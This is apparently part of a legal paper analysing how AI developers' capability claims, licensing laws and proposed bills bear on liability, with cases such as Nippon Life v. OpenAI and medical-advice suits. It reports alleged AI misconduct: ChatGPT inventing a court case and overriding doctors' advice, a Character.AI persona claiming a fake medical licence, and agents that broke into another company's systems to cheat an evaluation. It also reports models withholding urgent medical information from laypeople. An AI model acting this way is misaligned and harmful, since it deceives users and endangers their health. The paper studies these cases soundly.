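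Even complete evidence for a developer's claims would only partly show that it had taken enough care. By the majority's reasoning in the melanoma cases, a company could sell an app that is right 60% of the time if it said so plainly, and its claim would be fully substantiated. But if its engineers knew how to reach 80% for a few thousand dollars and didn't, a user whose cancer the app missed would still have a good argument that they were careless. A company that made no claims would need no evidence under these rules, however many people relied on its product.

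A court could still use the rule more narrowly. If a developer advertised a particular ability it had never tested, the jury could treat that as evidence of carelessness, but the user would still have to prove that the carelessness led to the injury. A developer with good tests could show them to the jury, but the tests wouldn't excuse ignoring a fault they had found.

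## Chatbots presented as doctors and lawyers

Under advertising law, a developer with good enough evidence may say that its chatbot diagnoses as well as a doctor, but it may not say that the chatbot is a doctor, whatever its evidence. This is because each American state decides who may practise medicine or law there and forbids everyone else to do so.

Licensing law mostly does not restrict claims of skill, but it forbids unlicensed people to use a licensed title or do licensed work, even if they do it well. OpenAI claimed a skill when it compared ChatGPT's written answers with physicians'. A chatbot that calls itself a physician claims a title, and one that diagnoses an illness or drafts a court motion does licensed work, whatever it is called. A retired surgeon whose licence has lapsed breaks the licensing law by operating on a neighbour, while a licensed surgeon who botches an operation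 may be liable for malpractice but has not broken that law.

The usual justification for licensing is that clients can't judge an adviser's skill in advance, so the state checks it for them. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, adds that the rules for lawyers protect the integrity of the legal system. These rules used to be much looser in some states. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, explaining that the law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

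### An insurer sues over its opponent's chatbot

The best-known test of these laws against an AI company is also under way in Illinois. Nippon Life, the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March (Nippon Life, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre had claimed disability benefits under a policy Nippon issued to her employer. The insurer stopped paying in 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't.

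According to the insurer, Dela Torre gave the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion arguing, among other things, that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case and found the settlement valid. Dela Torre then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, in which she has filed 44 motions and similar requests. One of her filings cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that doesn't exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, it produced a summary.

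The judge has ruled on the settlement, but ChatGPT's part in the filings is still an allegation. Nippon Life supports that allegation partly by pointing out that Dela Torre's documents share their phrasing, layout and scales-of-justice icons with ChatGPT's output. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

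Nippon has not sued for negligence and would have struggled to make that claim, because it was Dela Torre's opponent. Even a human lawyer who gives a client terrible advice normally owes the other side no duty of care.

The insurer, Nippon, also does not allege that OpenAI's marketing misled anyone. Its complaint does not say that Dela Torre trusted ChatGPT because OpenAI promoted its bar exam score, though National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) describes that promotion as a reason. Nippon mentions the score once, as 297 (OpenAI reported 298), to point out that ChatGPT passed the exam but has no licence anywhere. The doubts about how well GPT-4 really did on the exam therefore hardly matter to this suit.

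Nippon gives more weight to OpenAI's change to its usage policies on 29 October 2025, which barred tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. It alleges that nothing in the terms had previously stopped people from using ChatGPT for legal advice, and treats the delay as a sign of complicity. By contrast, the lawyers for Scott Winters, the pastor who had a pulmonary embolism, allege in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* that OpenAI already prohibited users from giving other people medical advice through ChatGPT, and that the revision extended the ban to people seeking advice for themselves. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said at the time that the revision was not a new change to the terms.

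Whoever is right, the date of the new policy is weak evidence of fault. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove fault by pointing to a precaution the defendant took after the harm, because that might discourage companies from taking precautions. Nippon could make a better argument that OpenAI restricted what users may do but left ChatGPT able to draft legal motions. OpenAI could hardly say it never thought of a use it had forbidden in writing.

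### "Neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill"

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), it argued that ChatGPT, which isn't a person, "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". The company also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, that she was responsible for her own arguments, and that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

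Kalish thinks OpenAI wants the benefits of two incompatible positions, because it also told the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice". The contrast with its public statements is even sharper. The company announced a bar exam score in the top 10%, and its chief executive compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert on any subject.

OpenAI could answer that a book of legal forms has no legal knowledge either, yet it helps people who can't afford a lawyer. In *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), New York's highest court held that publishing a popular guide to avoiding probate was not the practice of law, because its author had given general advice and had not advised any particular reader.

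Courts have been stricter with software that tailors its answers. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a man had paid to use a website that turned his answers to its questions into a bankruptcy petition. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the site's owner had practised law without a licence under California's rules. The court relied on the combination of the owner's claims and the program's work. The owner had promised services comparable to those of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer" and called the program "an expert system". The program had done a lawyer's work by choosing which exemptions the man should claim and supplying legal citations. If Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT did at least as much legal work for Dela Torre.

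Texas chose a more lenient rule after a federal judge there held in 1999 that selling the program *Quicken Family Lawyer* was the unauthorised practice of law. The legislature promptly exempted software that states clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. OpenAI's terms contain a similar warning, but a judge might not find a warning placed there conspicuous.

Nippon has replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. It cites OpenAI's own report on AI agents that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to show that the tool can act with something like intent. According to Kalish, OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" and said that they acted to "cheat the evaluation". Those statements concerned a different system doing a different task, so they are poor evidence that anyone intended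 Dela Torre to break her settlement.

The insurer may also have picked the wrong law. It sued under a nineteenth-century statute aimed at unlicensed individuals and did not plead a 1917 Illinois act that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 act the more obvious fit. The judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss when he wrote on 9 October 2026.

### A chatbot that said it had a medical licence

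Dela Torre knew she was using software. Pennsylvania's 2026 suit against Character Technologies centres on a false professional title. The company's service, Character.AI, lets people talk to characters that other users created. The state alleges that a character presented as a psychiatrist told an investigator it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. The company says its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that disclaimers in every chat make this clear.

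The investigator was not deceived or hurt. That would end most misrepresentation suits, but a state can enforce its licensing law without showing that anyone was deceived or hurt. It can ask a court to order the company to stop. Such an order might protect future users, but it would not compensate a patient who had already followed the character's advice.

Nobody at Character Technologies wrote the sentence about the licence, which raises the question of whether the company made the claim. If a novelist asks a chatbot to play a surgeon and it says it has been operating for twenty years, nobody has claimed anything, because the novelist wanted fiction. But a frightened user who stops the role-play to ask whether the chatbot is really a doctor wants a fact. A company can't foresee every sentence its model will produce, but it can easily foresee that question, test the model on it and train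 the model to answer truthfully.

A sensible rule would therefore treat a system's statement about itself as its maker's claim if an ordinary user would take the statement seriously and the maker could reasonably have prevented it. The rule is harder to apply if the user who created the character typed "licensed psychiatrist" into its description, because the company can then say that the title came from someone else. That excuse is weaker for the licence number if the company's model made it up.

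Other law gives some support to this rule. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible for its chatbot's words because the chatbot was part of its website. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). That stops a developer from blaming its chatbot as if it were an independent wrongdoer, but it doesn't establish that the developer was careless or that everything the chatbot says counts as the developer's advertising.

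### Acting like a doctor without saying so

Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT behaved like a doctor, though not that it explicitly claimed to be one, and that its cautions faded as he came to trust it. In October 2024 he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was setting doses of supplements for him. In June it approved his taking two antidepressants together and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". A hospital doctor later wrote that he didn't believe Winters had dysautonomia.

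The day after the embolism, ChatGPT advised Winters against the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. When he said that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it warned that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation".

The complaint contains eight counts, some of which differ only in legal form. OpenAI's public statements play a small part in most of them.

| Count | What the model did, or how OpenAI built it | What OpenAI said |
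|---|---|---|
| Defective design (two counts) | Flattering replies, stored memories, no hard stop in a medical crisis | Very little |
| Failure to warn (two counts) | Dangerous advice above a one-line caution about mistakes | Marketing of built-in safeguards |
| Negligence through breach of licensing laws | Diagnoses, doses and treatment plans | Very little |
| Unfair competition | Advice that seemed to come from a qualified source | Promotion of safety features that allegedly failed routinely |
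| Altman's personal negligence | Months of safety testing squeezed into days | Nothing |
| Invasion of privacy | Features that fostered dependence | Nothing |

Parts of Tech Justice Law's pleading look borrowed from another case. One design count alleges that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", although this case concerns a blood clot. OpenAI replied that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

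Tech Justice Law also represents Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, whose son Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* attributes his death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax (a sedative) and kratom (a herbal drug).

The parents say ChatGPT refused to answer their son's questions about recreational drugs in April 2024, but began advising him after OpenAI released GPT-4o the following month. On the day he died, it allegedly suggested Xanax for the nausea that kratom was causing. Earlier in the same conversation, it had said that mixing such drugs is "how people stop breathing", according to PPC Land.

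The parents' nine counts resemble Winters's but add wrongful death. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes their allegation that ChatGPT was "presenting itself as an expert in dosing and interactions". That claim of skill came from the chatbot's answers. Sam believed that ChatGPT must be right, as he once explained to his mother, because it could draw on "everything on the internet", a reason that had little to do with OpenAI's announcements.

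OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, and that the company has since improved how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. Retiring a product doesn't excuse harm it already caused, but the improvements are relevant to the parents' request that the court suspend ChatGPT Health until outside experts find it safe.

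More suits have followed. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026) reports on one by David Rosenthal of Washington state. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he was soon in hospital with mental health problems. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes another negligence count based on California's professional licensing code.

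A business owner's suit from July depends much more on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), the owner alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice, and that the owner ended up with defective confidentiality agreements as a result. It makes sense that this plaintiff needs OpenAI's statements more than Winters does, because courts are slower to find a duty of care when the only loss is money.

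### California's titles and New York's answers

California already reserved terms such as "physician" and "M.D." for licence holders. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends those restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also bans any phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. Because the law covers functionality, a company can break it through its chatbot's replies as well as the text on its website.

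An app called "Dr Ada, M.D." would plainly break this law, and so would a chatbot that signed its messages "your physician". OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT with physicians probably would not, because it tells readers that software wrote the answers and doesn't imply that a doctor did.

Other states have set different rules. In 2025, Nevada prohibited AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, so that capability claim is unlawful in itself. The same year, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, however they describe the service.

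A New York bill, S7263, would go furthest. It would bar a chatbot's owner from letting it give any "substantive response" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill covers medicine, law and several other professions. An injured user could sue for damages, and the owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

The bill would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person, because a court would only have to ask whether a human could lawfully have given the same answer. It might also prevent many useful answers, since "substantive" could cover explaining a blood test or telling a tenant how much notice a landlord must give. A cautious company would block such questions, which would most hurt people with no doctor or lawyer to ask.

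### Turning a statute into a standard of care

None of these laws specifies how good medical advice has to be. Winters's lawyers hope to derive a standard of care from two of them through negligence per se. Under that doctrine, a court can use a safety statute that covers the conduct in place of the jury's view of what a reasonable person would have done. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian usually can't argue that a careful driver might have done the same.

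Under California's Evidence Code, the injured person has to show that:

- the defendant broke a statute;
- the violation caused the injury;
- the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent;
- the injured person belongs to the group it was meant to protect.

The court then presumes that the defendant was careless. The defendant can still win by proving that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

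Suppose a woman in California uses the "Dr Ada, M.D." app in 2027 and describes her swollen calf. The app tells her to rest, and a clot reaches her lungs. The company has broken AB 489, which protects people like her from the danger of trusting a false doctor. Causation is harder to show. The title caused her injury if she would have called her own doctor had the app been named only "Ada", but not if she would have trusted it just as much under that name. Unlike in a misrepresentation suit, she doesn't have to prove reliance as a separate element, but she needs much the same evidence.

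Winters faces two further problems in relying on AB 489. It took effect more than five months after his embolism, and it bans terms and phrases, whereas his lawyers mostly complain of ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history. He has a better argument under California's older ban on practising medicine without a certificate, which applied throughout. He can argue that OpenAI should never have let ChatGPT diagnose him, and that without the diagnosis he would have gone to hospital. OpenAI will answer that he had his own reasons for staying at home.

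The lack of a licence doesn't prove a lack of skill. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine had treated a woman who then became paralysed. The trial judge let the jury treat the missing licence as evidence of negligence, and she won. New York's highest court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the missing licence had not hurt her if the chiropractor had shown the care and skill of a qualified practitioner, and that she could win by proving he hadn't. New York's legislature later reversed part of the decision, and unlicensed medical practice that causes an injury now counts there as initial evidence of negligence.

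The 1926 rule is the better one for chatbots. A chiropractor could study and get a medical licence, but no state licensing board will examine ChatGPT. If every diagnosis it gives is a violation, OpenAI could obey the law only by making it refuse to diagnose anyone, and careful testing would be no defence. Negligence per se would then amount to a ban on the service, enforced through lawsuits by injured users. A legislature may have good reasons to impose such a ban, but a jury considering one man's embolism is poorly suited to decide whether everyone else should lose the service.

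### Judging the work

*Brown v. Shyne* also suggests a more useful standard, which is that someone who treats patients without a licence must do it as well as a qualified practitioner would. If courts applied this standard to chatbots, a user who received a diagnosis would be entitled to one of ordinary professional quality, whether or not she had seen an advertisement.

The injury suits fit a duty based on the work a chatbot does better than one based on OpenAI's claims, because Winters and Sam Nelson seem to have come to trust ChatGPT mainly by using it. If the duty depended on claims, a company could avoid it by making none while its chatbot went on adjusting people's medication.

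Claims still help to show what work a company has taken on. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman described her husband's paralysis to a lawyer at a single free meeting. He told her he didn't think they had a case, and by the time she consulted someone else it was too late to sue. Pierga cites the Minnesota Supreme Court's test, under which a lawyer owes anyone who receives legal advice the same care as a client if "a reasonable person would rely" on the advice in those circumstances. She uses the test to argue that ChatGPT practised law, but it is more helpful on what an adviser owes, which was the issue in *Togstad*. A user who has read that ChatGPT's answers compare well with physicians' has a better reason to rely on them, and OpenAI has a weaker case for saying it only offered a research aid.

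Judging the work also burdens plaintiffs, who would have to prove that the answer was bad by professional standards. This is easy when a chatbot invents a court case, but harder when it reassures someone about a tender groin. Nippon avoids that burden by suing over the missing licence, so its case may end without a ruling on how good ChatGPT's legal advice had to be.

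## How a rule tying duty to claims could be written, and what it would encourage

Courts mostly have to fit capability claims into law developed for doctors, carmakers and sellers of goods. A legislature could instead write a rule stating how much a claim should affect the duty of care. It would first have to choose what to compare an AI system with, because the same product can meet the standard under one comparison and fail it under another.

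Suppose a company sells an app that tells people how urgently they need medical care, and advertises that the app recognises emergencies as well as an emergency doctor. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the app misses 8% of emergencies, while emergency doctors who see only the same typed messages miss 5%.

### Five ways to judge the app

The app fails the standard set by its own advertisement. The company can hardly call that standard unfair, since it chose the words. But if another company sells the same app without claiming anything, a court has no claims to judge it by.

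A court could look at the task instead. The app tells people whether to go to hospital, as doctors and triage nurses do, so the company would owe the same duty of care as anyone else who takes on that work. This approach covers a company that advertises nothing. It doesn't set a limit on how many misses are acceptable, so the court still needs something to compare the app with.

The obvious comparison is with a human professional. In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) argues that a company should be liable if its chatbot gives advice that "would create liability if provided by a human". He has proposed a similar rule for self-driving cars, making manufacturers liable for any accident that a reasonable human driver would have avoided. Neither rule depends on advertising. MacCarthy also gives disclaimers little weight, comparing them to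 a carmaker's announcement that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers shouldn't rely on them. This is a good argument against small print that disclaims a product's whole purpose, but a weaker one against a prominent statement that the app misses 8% of emergencies, because a worried user can still phone a nurse, while a driver has no substitute for brakes.

The app could also be compared with other AI systems that do the same job. This is one way the law might judge whether an AI system itself behaved reasonably, a question that the legal scholars Ryan Abbott, Karni Chagal-Feferkorn and Mihailis Diamantis have each explored. The app would look good if its rivals miss 10% of emergencies and bad if they miss 4%. The standard would rise as the technology improved. But a whole industry can be careless, and customers who read that the app matched a doctor expected more than an app that was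 better than poor rivals.

Finally, a court could ask what the company knew. The advertisement was reckless if an unpublished trial had shown the 8% miss rate, but the company did nothing wrong if a sound trial had wrongly suggested 5%. A rule that considered only what companies knew would reward them for not testing their products, so courts usually also consider what a company should have known.

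The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states written by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would require courts to consider whether people could understand and override a model, whether its developer had reasonable safety procedures, and whether the developer tested it properly before release, but it does not list advertising as a factor.

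### Four forms of a claim-based rule

A legislature that did want claims to count would have to define them. A workable definition would cover definite public statements about how well a system does a particular task, until the company corrects them just as publicly. The rule could then take one of four forms:

1. **Evidence.** A jury may consider the claim when it decides whether the company took reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove carelessness. Courts can often do this already, so this form would change the law least.
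2. **Rebuttable presumption.** If the injured person proves that the company made the claim and that the product fell short of it, the court presumes carelessness. The company can still win by proving that it was careful, for example with a sound trial that supported the claim. This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records.
3. **Minimum standard.** The claimed performance is the least the company must deliver, and careful work is no excuse for delivering less. The injured person can still argue that reasonable care required something better than the claim.
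4. **Warranty to everyone foreseeably affected.** The company is liable, without any proof of fault, to anyone harmed because the product does not match the claim. That includes people who never heard the claim, but the company owes them nothing beyond what it claimed.

The moral argument that developers invite people to rely on their claims better supports a duty to check those claims than a duty to deliver what the claims describe, so it fits the first two forms of the rule best. The other two need a different justification, such as the incentives they create.

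### Two Senate bills

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, comes closest to a warranty rule. An injured person could win by proving that the developer made an express warranty, that the product failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the harm. The bill defines an express warranty as "any material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" relating to the product. A court would probably read "material" as excluding puffery.

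The clause doesn't mention purchase or reliance, whereas section 402B requires someone to have relied on the claim. A patient who had never seen the triage app's advertisement could therefore sue if an app as good as advertised would have recognised her emergency. She could also sue over financial or reputational injury. Another clause makes terms of use unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, which could make OpenAI's $100 cap unenforceable.

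The bill, S. 2937, would apply to harm that happened before it became law if the lawsuit began afterwards. A company therefore couldn't protect itself by deleting an old announcement.

The AI LEAD Act also uses a presumption and a minimum standard, but ties neither to claims. It presumes that a danger is not obvious to users under 18, and it treats a product as defective if it violates an applicable safety regulation. Claims could still be evidence under its general requirement to use reasonable care in design and warnings.

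The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, uses claims in nearly the opposite way. It defines an "error" to include failing at a task that a product "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing", and makes the developer immune from liability for such errors when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer must also explain the product's known failures to professionals, and update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure.

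If a doctor used the triage app and it missed an emergency, the immunity could cover the failure that made the advertisement wrong. The company would lose that protection if it had been reckless or had knowingly misrepresented the app. Senator Lummis says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) that this is not blanket immunity and that professionals remain responsible for their advice. Holding professionals responsible is reasonable when they have time to check the output. The bill would not protect a developer from liability to someone like Scott Winters, who used ChatGPT without a professional.

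Neither bill had made much progress by the summer of 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists two cosponsors who joined in March 2026 but no roll-call votes, and Policy Soup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows the RISE Act still in committee. But legislators have continued to use the warranty form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would let people sue when an AI system does not conform to an express warranty. Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal discussion draft from March also includes warranty-based claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

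### What the triage app would cost its maker

The sponsors' summary of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, argues that liability will give companies a reason to put safety ahead of a quick release. Whether a claim-based rule would do so depends on how else a company could reduce its costs.

Suppose the triage app handles a million conversations a year, of which 20,000 concern real emergencies. Doctors would miss 1,000 of these, and the app misses 1,600. One missed emergency in ten leads to a serious injury that prompt care would have prevented, and each injury costs $500,000. The app's misses therefore lead to 160 injuries a year, compared with 100 if doctors had answered. The extra 60 injuries cost $30 million.

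To work out the company's liability, assume that everyone injured sues and that experts can tell from the transcripts which 60 users a competent doctor would have sent to hospital. The other 100 recover nothing. Without a claim-based rule, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of proving carelessness. Using the claim as evidence raises the chance to 40%, and the presumption raises it to 70%. Under the minimum standard or the warranty, all 60 win. The warranty also compensates four other people, such as a pedestrian hit by a user who blacked out at the wheel after the app told him he was fit to drive. Their injuries add $2 million. (Some bystanders might be able to sue for negligence too, but the calculation leaves that out.)

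The company has two ways to reduce this liability. It could spend $15 million a year to match the doctors' miss rate, perhaps by having nurses review doubtful answers. Or it could withdraw the claim, which would lose it a fifth of its users and $12 million in profit. If the users who left got care as good as a doctor's, the extra harm would fall to $24 million. The company would again have a 25% chance of paying for that harm, an expected cost of $6 million. Withdrawing the claim would therefore cost it a total of $18 million.

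| Form of rule | Keep the app and the claim | Improve the app | Withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim-based rule | $7.5 million | $15 million | $18 million |
| Evidence | $12 million | $15 million | $18 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | $21 million | $15 million | $18 million |
| Minimum standard | $30 million | $15 million | $18 million |
| Warranty to everyone affected | $32 million | $15 million | $18 million |

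Spending $15 million to prevent $30 million of injuries is worthwhile, but the company would do it only under the last three rules. Using the claim as evidence makes the company pay more without changing what it does. The result depends heavily on how many injured people sue. If only a third did, even the warranty would cost the company about $11 million, which is less than the $15 million needed to prevent the injuries, so the company would not change the app.

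Experts may not be able to tell which users a doctor would have saved. Each injured user could then show only that 60 of the 160 injuries, or 37.5%, were due to the app's shortfall. A civil claim normally has to be more likely true than not, so all 160 could lose. If the app missed 12% of emergencies, it would injure 240 people, 140 of them (58%) because of the shortfall. All 240 might then win, including 100 whom a doctor would not have saved. The same problem would arise under the AI LEAD Act, which requires the injured person to prove causation.

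Some courts have softened this rule in medical cases. Gringras's *Defensive AI* describes a Washington case, *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), in which a missed diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The court allowed compensation for the lost 14 percentage points. By similar reasoning, each of the 160 users could recover 37.5% of their loss, and the company would pay a total of $30 million, equal to the extra harm.

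### When it pays not to test

So far the company has known its miss rate. Suppose instead that before launch it thinks the app is equally likely to miss 5% or 8% of emergencies, and that a $1 million trial would reveal which rate is correct.

Under the presumption, launching without a trial carries an expected liability of $10.5 million, half the figure in the table. If the company runs the trial, it spends $1 million and has a 50% chance of needing the $15 million improvement. The expected cost is $8.5 million, so running the trial is cheaper than launching without one.

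The outcome is worse if the claim is only evidence. Launching untested then carries an expected liability of $6 million. If the company runs the trial, gets the bad result and launches anyway, a jury that sees the result is more likely to find it careless. Suppose the chance of that finding rises from 40% to 60%, which raises the expected liability to $18 million. The company would rather improve the app for $15 million, so the expected cost of testing is again $8.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than launching untested.

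The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses this by requiring developers to keep records of their tests for at least six years and allowing courts to draw an adverse inference against a developer that can't produce them. If missing records also raised the chance of liability to 60%, launching the app untested would carry an expected liability of $9 million, which would make the trial worth running.

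### Quieter advertising for the same product

One objection to any claim-based rule is that companies will change their advertising and sell the same product. The figures in the table don't show this danger because the claim in that example is very profitable. If the claim earned less than $9 million a year, the company would make more money by withdrawing it than by improving the app, and 48 of the 60 extra injuries would still occur.

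A court could prevent this by judging the app's work whether or not the company advertised it. If the presumption applied to anyone who offered triage, the company would still have a 70% chance of paying after it withdrew the claim, and its expected liability would be $16.8 million. It would then choose the $15 million improvement even if the claim had earned it nothing.

But letting a company withdraw a claim can be better than holding it to a professional's standard. Suppose nobody knows how to improve the app, and its users would miss 15% of emergencies without it. They would then suffer 300 injuries a year, compared with 160 with the app. If a rule charged the company $30 million for falling short of doctors, the company might close the app, leading to 140 more injuries a year. Under a claim-based rule, it could keep the app on the market by plainly stating the app's 8% miss rate. Whether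 withdrawing the claim is an evasion or a good outcome therefore depends on whether the company could have afforded to fix the fault.

Another possibility is to ban the claim. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill, the People-First Chatbot Act, that would stop chatbot providers from implying that their output is equivalent to a licensed professional's. This would get rid of false comparisons with doctors, but a company that had spent $15 million to make the comparison true couldn't tell anyone, so it would have one less reason to spend the money.

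### Publishing fewer test results

If a published result can increase a company's liability, the company may publish less. An exact figure is safer than a slogan, but companies update their models often, and a figure that was accurate when published may be wrong a year later. A cautious lawyer might advise against publishing any figure that isn't required.

Developers must publish some results by law. A 2025 California law makes the largest developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would add federal reporting duties and mandatory outside audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). If every required figure became a warranty, companies would have a reason to choose uninformative tests and describe the results vaguely.

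A statute could provide that when the law requires a company to publish a result and the method used, the result is not a promise about future performance. Injured people could still use it to show what the company knew. The exemption would have to cover only the report itself. Otherwise a company could put "matches emergency doctors" in a safety report and quote it in advertisements without being held to it.

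The RISE Act instead rewards publication with immunity. Although that would probably lead developers to publish more model cards, it has a serious drawback: a patient hurt by a carelessly built but well-documented system might recover nothing from its developer. A smaller reward would be to let developers use the published record in their favour when they try to rebut a presumption of carelessness.

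### A stroke detector and a chatbot

A company that sells a stroke detector has to say it detects strokes, or hospitals won't know what it is for. A general chatbot can assess the same symptoms even if its developer has never mentioned strokes. A claim-based rule would therefore set a higher duty of care for the specialised product, although its maker may well have tested it more thoroughly for that task.

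The problem is bigger for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. The agent might have to choose products, write advertisements and deal with suppliers, and its developer may not have claimed that it was skilled at any of these. If the developer has only boasted that the agent can do anything, a court may dismiss that as puffery, in which case the vaguest claim would carry the least legal risk.

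The Future of Life Institute would favour specialised products instead. Its bill leaves out models designed and used only for a single well-defined task, such as the stroke detector. For general models, courts would have to look for safety testing in any high-risk field where people will foreseeably use them, such as medicine, even if the developer makes no claims about it.

A legislature could reach a similar result within a claim-based rule by treating a general developer as claiming ordinary competence at any task it knows people commonly use the product for, unless it has clearly told them not to. The AI LEAD Act contains the beginnings of such a rule. If a developer doesn't specify an intended use, the bill would have one inferred from the target market and how the developer distributes the product, but only to decide whether another company deploying the product has misused or modified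 it. If the same inference applied to developers' own liability, it would rest mostly on the task, and claims would be one piece of evidence about what that task was.

### Advice that a system holds back

Companies might also respond to liability by making their systems say less. Gringras thinks this has already happened. In his study IatroBench, he tested six leading models and found that they gave users who presented themselves as physicians critical medical information that they withheld from ordinary people. In his example, a woman has persistent headaches, trouble with her peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss, which suggest a pituitary tumour. The chatbot tells her that screens cause eye strain, but it recommends an urgent scan when a physician describes the same symptoms.

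Gringras argues that withholding can create liability. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people who choose to help someone can be liable for doing it carelessly if that increases the danger or if the person is hurt by relying on them. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), New York police had regularly supplied a guard at a school crossing, so parents let their children walk alone. One day no guard came and a car hit a child. The court held the city liable. Gringras thinks AI companies have encouraged similar reliance through their health features and marketing. He compares their disclaimers to a sign at the crossing that denies responsibility while a uniformed guard stands next to it.

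This is a good argument against false reassurance, but it does little to discourage outright refusal. Gringras accepts that the companies had no duty to answer health questions and are liable only for the help they chose to give. A user whose chatbot refuses to answer is still worried and may call a doctor, but people who have no doctor to call lose the most.

A claim-based rule gives a company less reason to refuse to answer questions than a professional standard does, because the company can keep answering them if it stops comparing its system with doctors. Under such a rule, a claim to match doctors should cover false alarms as well as missed emergencies. If the triage app sent everyone to hospital, it would miss no emergencies and its advertisement would seem to be true, but it would send 980,000 people a year to hospital unnecessarily.

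### Boasts of skill and warnings of danger

Developers also talk publicly about how dangerous their systems could be. These warnings are relevant to foreseeability, because a company that has described a danger can't easily deny that it expected harm of that kind. Claims of skill can raise the standard of care because they encourage people to rely on a system, which warnings don't do.

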